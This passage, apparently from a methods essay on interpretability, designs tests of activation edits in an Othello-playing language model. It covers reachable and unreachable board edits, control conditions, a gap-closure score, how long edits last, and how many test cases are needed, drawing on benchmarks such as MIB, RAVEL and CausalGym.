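The test set must include game stage as a factor, because the model may use its board representation differently as the game goes on. In slides on their Othello experiments, Hazineh and Zhang limit their causal claim to certain layers and game lengths.

Some combinations don't exist or are very rare, such as reachable flips in the first three moves and reachable erasures early in the game. It is better to leave these combinations out than to represent them with a few odd positions.

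A flip leaves the same squares occupied, so any game that reaches the target board must contain the same moves in a different order. A program can therefore look for reachable flips by swapping two moves in the transcript, checking that the new game is legal, and keeping it if the final board differs from the original by one or two discs. A transcript of 20 moves has only 190 such swaps, so this search is quick. If no swap works, the target may still be reachable through a larger reordering, so showing that it is unreachable requires the slower searches described earlier.

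Random sampling also tends to produce uninformative cases. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate the parts of a model responsible for a behaviour, points out this problem for language models. In one of its tasks, the model adds 17 and 25, and the researcher replaces the value of the part that may represent the carried 1 with its value from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried. If the method has found the right part, the answer changes from 42 to 32. In about half of randomly chosen pairs, both sums have the same carry, so the answer should stay the same whether or not the method works.

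A researcher can often make a matched pair from two edits to the same transcript. For example, after C4, C3, E6, C5, one edit could flip D4 to black and the other could flip D5 to white.

| Flip | Reachable? | N | Move lost | Move gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4 to black | Yes | 5 | D3 | B6 |
| D5 to white | No | 5 | D3 | C6 |

This is a much fairer comparison than D4 with C4, whose flip replaces two moves. The two flips still differ in that the first gives Black a disc and the second takes one away, so the test set should contain equal numbers of both kinds in each group. Matching discards cases that have no counterpart in the other group, and the results may not apply to those.

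### A real game for each reachable target

Language-model benchmarks commonly pair each input with another that differs in the property being studied. *MIB* fixes these pairs in advance to test every method on the same task, and the shared task described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) kept the same pairs throughout training, validation and testing. Nanda and colleagues similarly paired 4,569 partial Othello games that included a particular move with legal versions in which that move was replaced. They used the pairs to find which attention heads record that a square is full, not to check edited predictions.

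For a reachable target, the second transcript shows what the model does when it arrives at that board normally, a comparison that Hazineh and colleagues made for their board swaps. Let $P_0$ be the unedited output on the original transcript, $P_e$ the edited output, and $P'$ the unedited output on the second transcript. Using the total variation distance $\delta$ from the previous discussion of scoring, the share of the gap that the edit closes is

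$$1 - \frac{\delta(P_e, P')}{\delta(P_0, P')}.$$

Suppose the model spreads its probability evenly over the legal moves in both real games. Flipping D4 should then move 20% of the probability from D3 to B6. If the edit moves only 15%, the top-N error is zero, but the edit has closed 75% of the gap. The share of the gap closed also works as a measure for models trained on human games, because it doesn't assume that every legal move should be equally likely.

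The second transcript can also help explain failures. Yao and colleagues replaced the activation they wanted to correct with one computed from the real observation. This improved later predictions in all nine combinations of model and task and beat the best fitted edit in eight, so the fitted edits were missing corrections that were possible at that point in the model. They then shortened the replacement to the length of the fitted edit. In one case the shortened version helped little, which meant the fitted edit was mostly too small. In another it still helped while the fitted edit did harm, so the fitted edit was in the wrong direction.

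An Othello researcher could also replace the full activation at a layer with the activation from the second transcript. If the full replacement fails at some layer, a failed probe edit there is little evidence against the probe. When possible, the two transcripts should end with the same move, because otherwise the replacement will change the model's record of the last move as well as the board.

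Mueller and colleagues discard pairs if the model gets either input wrong. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) generally keeps only the cases a model gets right without an edit. Doing this in Othello would separate failed edits from ordinary mistakes. Researchers should report how many cases they discard at each stage of the game, because the model makes more mistakes later on.

### Controls

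*RAVEL* tests whether a method can change one fact about a thing without changing others. For example, an edit that moves Paris to Asia should change which continent the model says Paris is in, but not which language it says is spoken there. Huang and colleagues score these two requirements separately, then average the scores. In Othello, the equivalent of the second requirement is an edit that should not change the legal moves.

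The examples below use the position after C4, C3, E6, C5. The main edit flips D4 to black, which should replace D3 with B6.

| Control | Expected result | Rival explanation it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Erase E6, which changes no legal move | Same five moves | The edit disrupts predictions even when they should stay the same |
| Push D4 towards "yours", which it already is | Same five moves | The push changes the moves, whatever contents it encodes |
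| Add a random direction of equal length | Same five moves | Any disturbance of that size has the same effect |
| Flip D5 instead of D4 | D3 replaced by C6, not B6 | Any change to a nearby disc has the same effect |
| Use a probe trained on shuffled boards | No move towards B6 | Probe training produces a useful direction even without true labels |
| Repeat the whole procedure on an untrained model | No match with the target board | The method can force the right moves out of any network |

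The second control would have been easy to overlook without Yao and colleagues' results. A fitted edit beat the full replacement in only one combination, where it improved later predictions by 3.22 percentage points. The same editor also improved them by 3.22 points when asked to make no change. It had evidently learned a general correction to the model's predictions rather than how to carry out particular requests.

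Random directions are a weak control on their own in both Othello and chess. A stronger control would use the difference between activations from two unrelated games at the same move number, scaled to the length of the intervention vector. That direction encodes differences between boards, but not the specific change the intervention is meant to make.

In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) show how much a control can change a comparison. They tested editing methods on 29 grammar tasks, each with 400 training examples and 100 separate test examples. Their score measures how far an edit shifts the model from one continuation towards another, where zero means no effect. On the largest model, distributed alignment search, which trains a direction on the model's output, scored 9.95. Linear probes scored 3.42 and random directions 0.01. They then replaced the correct continuations with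 arbitrary words, such as "dog" for "he" and "give" for "she", and subtracted each method's score on this meaningless task. This lowered alignment search to 2.48, below the probes at 3.79.

Alignment search also had an effect on a newly initialised model, so the untrained-model control matters most for edits that researchers train or tune on the predicted moves. Adding directions from an untrained model to the trained one would be less useful, because the two models' activations have no shared meaning and the directions would resemble random ones.

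For the shuffled-label control, researchers should exchange boards only between positions with the same move number. The probe can then learn how often each square is full at that stage, but nothing about the particular game. Researchers must also scale its directions to the length of the real probe's directions, or they may fail just because they are short. Chawla and colleagues used shuffled probes to judge how similar two games' directions were, but didn't include them in their published comparison of edits.

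### Fixing the strength and the layers

Researchers should choose the strength and the layers on the tuning set, using a rule they have written down, and then keep them fixed. The rule might be to take the setting with the fewest failed cases, and the weaker setting in a tie. If flips and erasures each get their own strength, both should get the same number of tuning attempts, because the type with more attempts would otherwise have an advantage.

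Limiting the length of the edit also helps. Yao and colleagues capped most of their fitted edits at the 90th percentile of the corrections in their training data. For Othello, the natural reference length is the distance between activations from pairs of real transcripts whose boards differ by one disc. A much longer edit is likely to move the model's activations outside their normal range.

### Does the edit last beyond one move?

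Yao and colleagues make one edit and then let the model run for eight more steps without further help. In one example, replacing an activation raised the accuracy of the predicted terrain from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight steps later, accuracy was 70.0% with the edit and 61.3% without it, so the benefit had shrunk from 24.2 percentage points to 8.7.

In the Othello version, the move added after the edit has to be legal on both boards. If it were legal only on the target board, the transcript would contain an illegal move, and the model might respond to that move's illegality instead of the edit.

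Suppose the researcher flips C4 to black after the moves C4, C3, E6, C5 and then adds D3 for Black. On the real board, White can now play E2, E3, F4, F5, F6 or F7. On the target board, White can play only E3, F5 or F6. If the flip lasts, the model should stop predicting E2, F4 and F7. The baseline is the unedited model's output on the same transcript, including D3.

The model may recompute the real board from earlier moves, so failure here would not mean that it ignores its board. Success would be more informative, because it would show that the model carries some of its board forward instead of recomputing everything. The added move is the same with and without the edit, so any difference must come from later layers reading the edited activations at the previous move.

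Yao and colleagues traced such routes by restoring one part of a model at a time to its unedited state. Restoring one model's recurrent memory removed most of the lasting effect, while restoring its latest sampled state made little difference. For Othello-GPT, researchers could restore the edited activations one layer at a time and see when E2, F4 and F7 return.

### How many cases are enough?

A simple way to score each case is to count it as a failure if it has any top-N error at all. Suppose the true failure rate is $p$ and the cases are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score:

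$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

| Cases without a failure | Failure rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 125 | 2.4% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Comparing two groups takes more cases. If each group has 50 cases and one has no failures, the other needs at least six for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level (Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.056 for five failures and 0.027 for six). To have an 80% chance of seeing at least six, the second group needs a true failure rate of about 15%. Groups of 50 can therefore detect an edit that fails often, but not the small differences in the published Othello results.

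The upper limits on the failure rates for Li and colleagues' natural and unnatural cases are 6% and 3%. To have an 80% chance of telling these rates apart, researchers need about 750 independent cases in each group.

### A design with 2,000 cases

The following design has 16 groups of 125 cases, for the same total as Li and colleagues' benchmark.

| Edit | Target | After 5–11 moves | After 12–27 moves | After 28–50 moves |
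|---|---|---|---|---|
| One flip | Reachable | 125 | 125 | 125 |
| One flip | Unreachable | 125 | 125 | – |
| Two flips | Reachable | 125 | 125 | 125 |
| Two flips | Unreachable | 125 | 125 | – |
| One erasure | Unreachable | 125 | 125 | 125, undecided |
| One filling | Unreachable | 125 | 125 | 125, undecided |

The choice of stages depends on which positions researchers can prove reachable or unreachable. After 11 moves without a forfeited turn, there are 15 discs on the board, and Takizawa has already listed the reachable positions with 15 discs. After 27 moves there are 31 discs, the most that Takizawa's backward search had to handle. Proving that later boards are unreachable may take too much computation, so the last column has no groups of unreachable flips, and whether its erasures and fillings are reachable stays undecided. Even in the middle column, proving that enough flips are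 unreachable could take most of the work.

The main comparisons combine several groups:

- **Reachability:** 500 reachable flips against 500 unreachable ones, from the first two stages. This has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 3% and 7%.
- **Type of edit:** 250 single flips, 250 erasures and 250 fillings, all unreachable and from the first two stages. Any two types would have to differ by about 3% to 9%.
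- **Number of squares:** 625 single flips against 625 double flips. To check for interference, researchers should also make each half of a double flip on its own, at the same strength.

The controls mostly reuse these transcripts, but edits that change no legal move need their own cases, perhaps 125 for each stage. The tuning set is separate from all of these.

Researchers should name the main comparisons before running the test. With 16 groups and a 5% threshold, nearly one group on average would look unusual by chance alone. When Yao and colleagues widened their intervals to allow for nine comparisons, one difference that had looked clear no longer did.

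This design is still too small to settle whether unreachable boards are easier if the gap is only 6% against 3%. Using 190 cases in each group would give the reachability comparison 760 on each side, which is enough, and raise the total to 3,040. Taking the reachable and unreachable flips from the same transcripts could reduce the number of cases needed, because a transcript that is difficult for one edit may well be difficult for the other.
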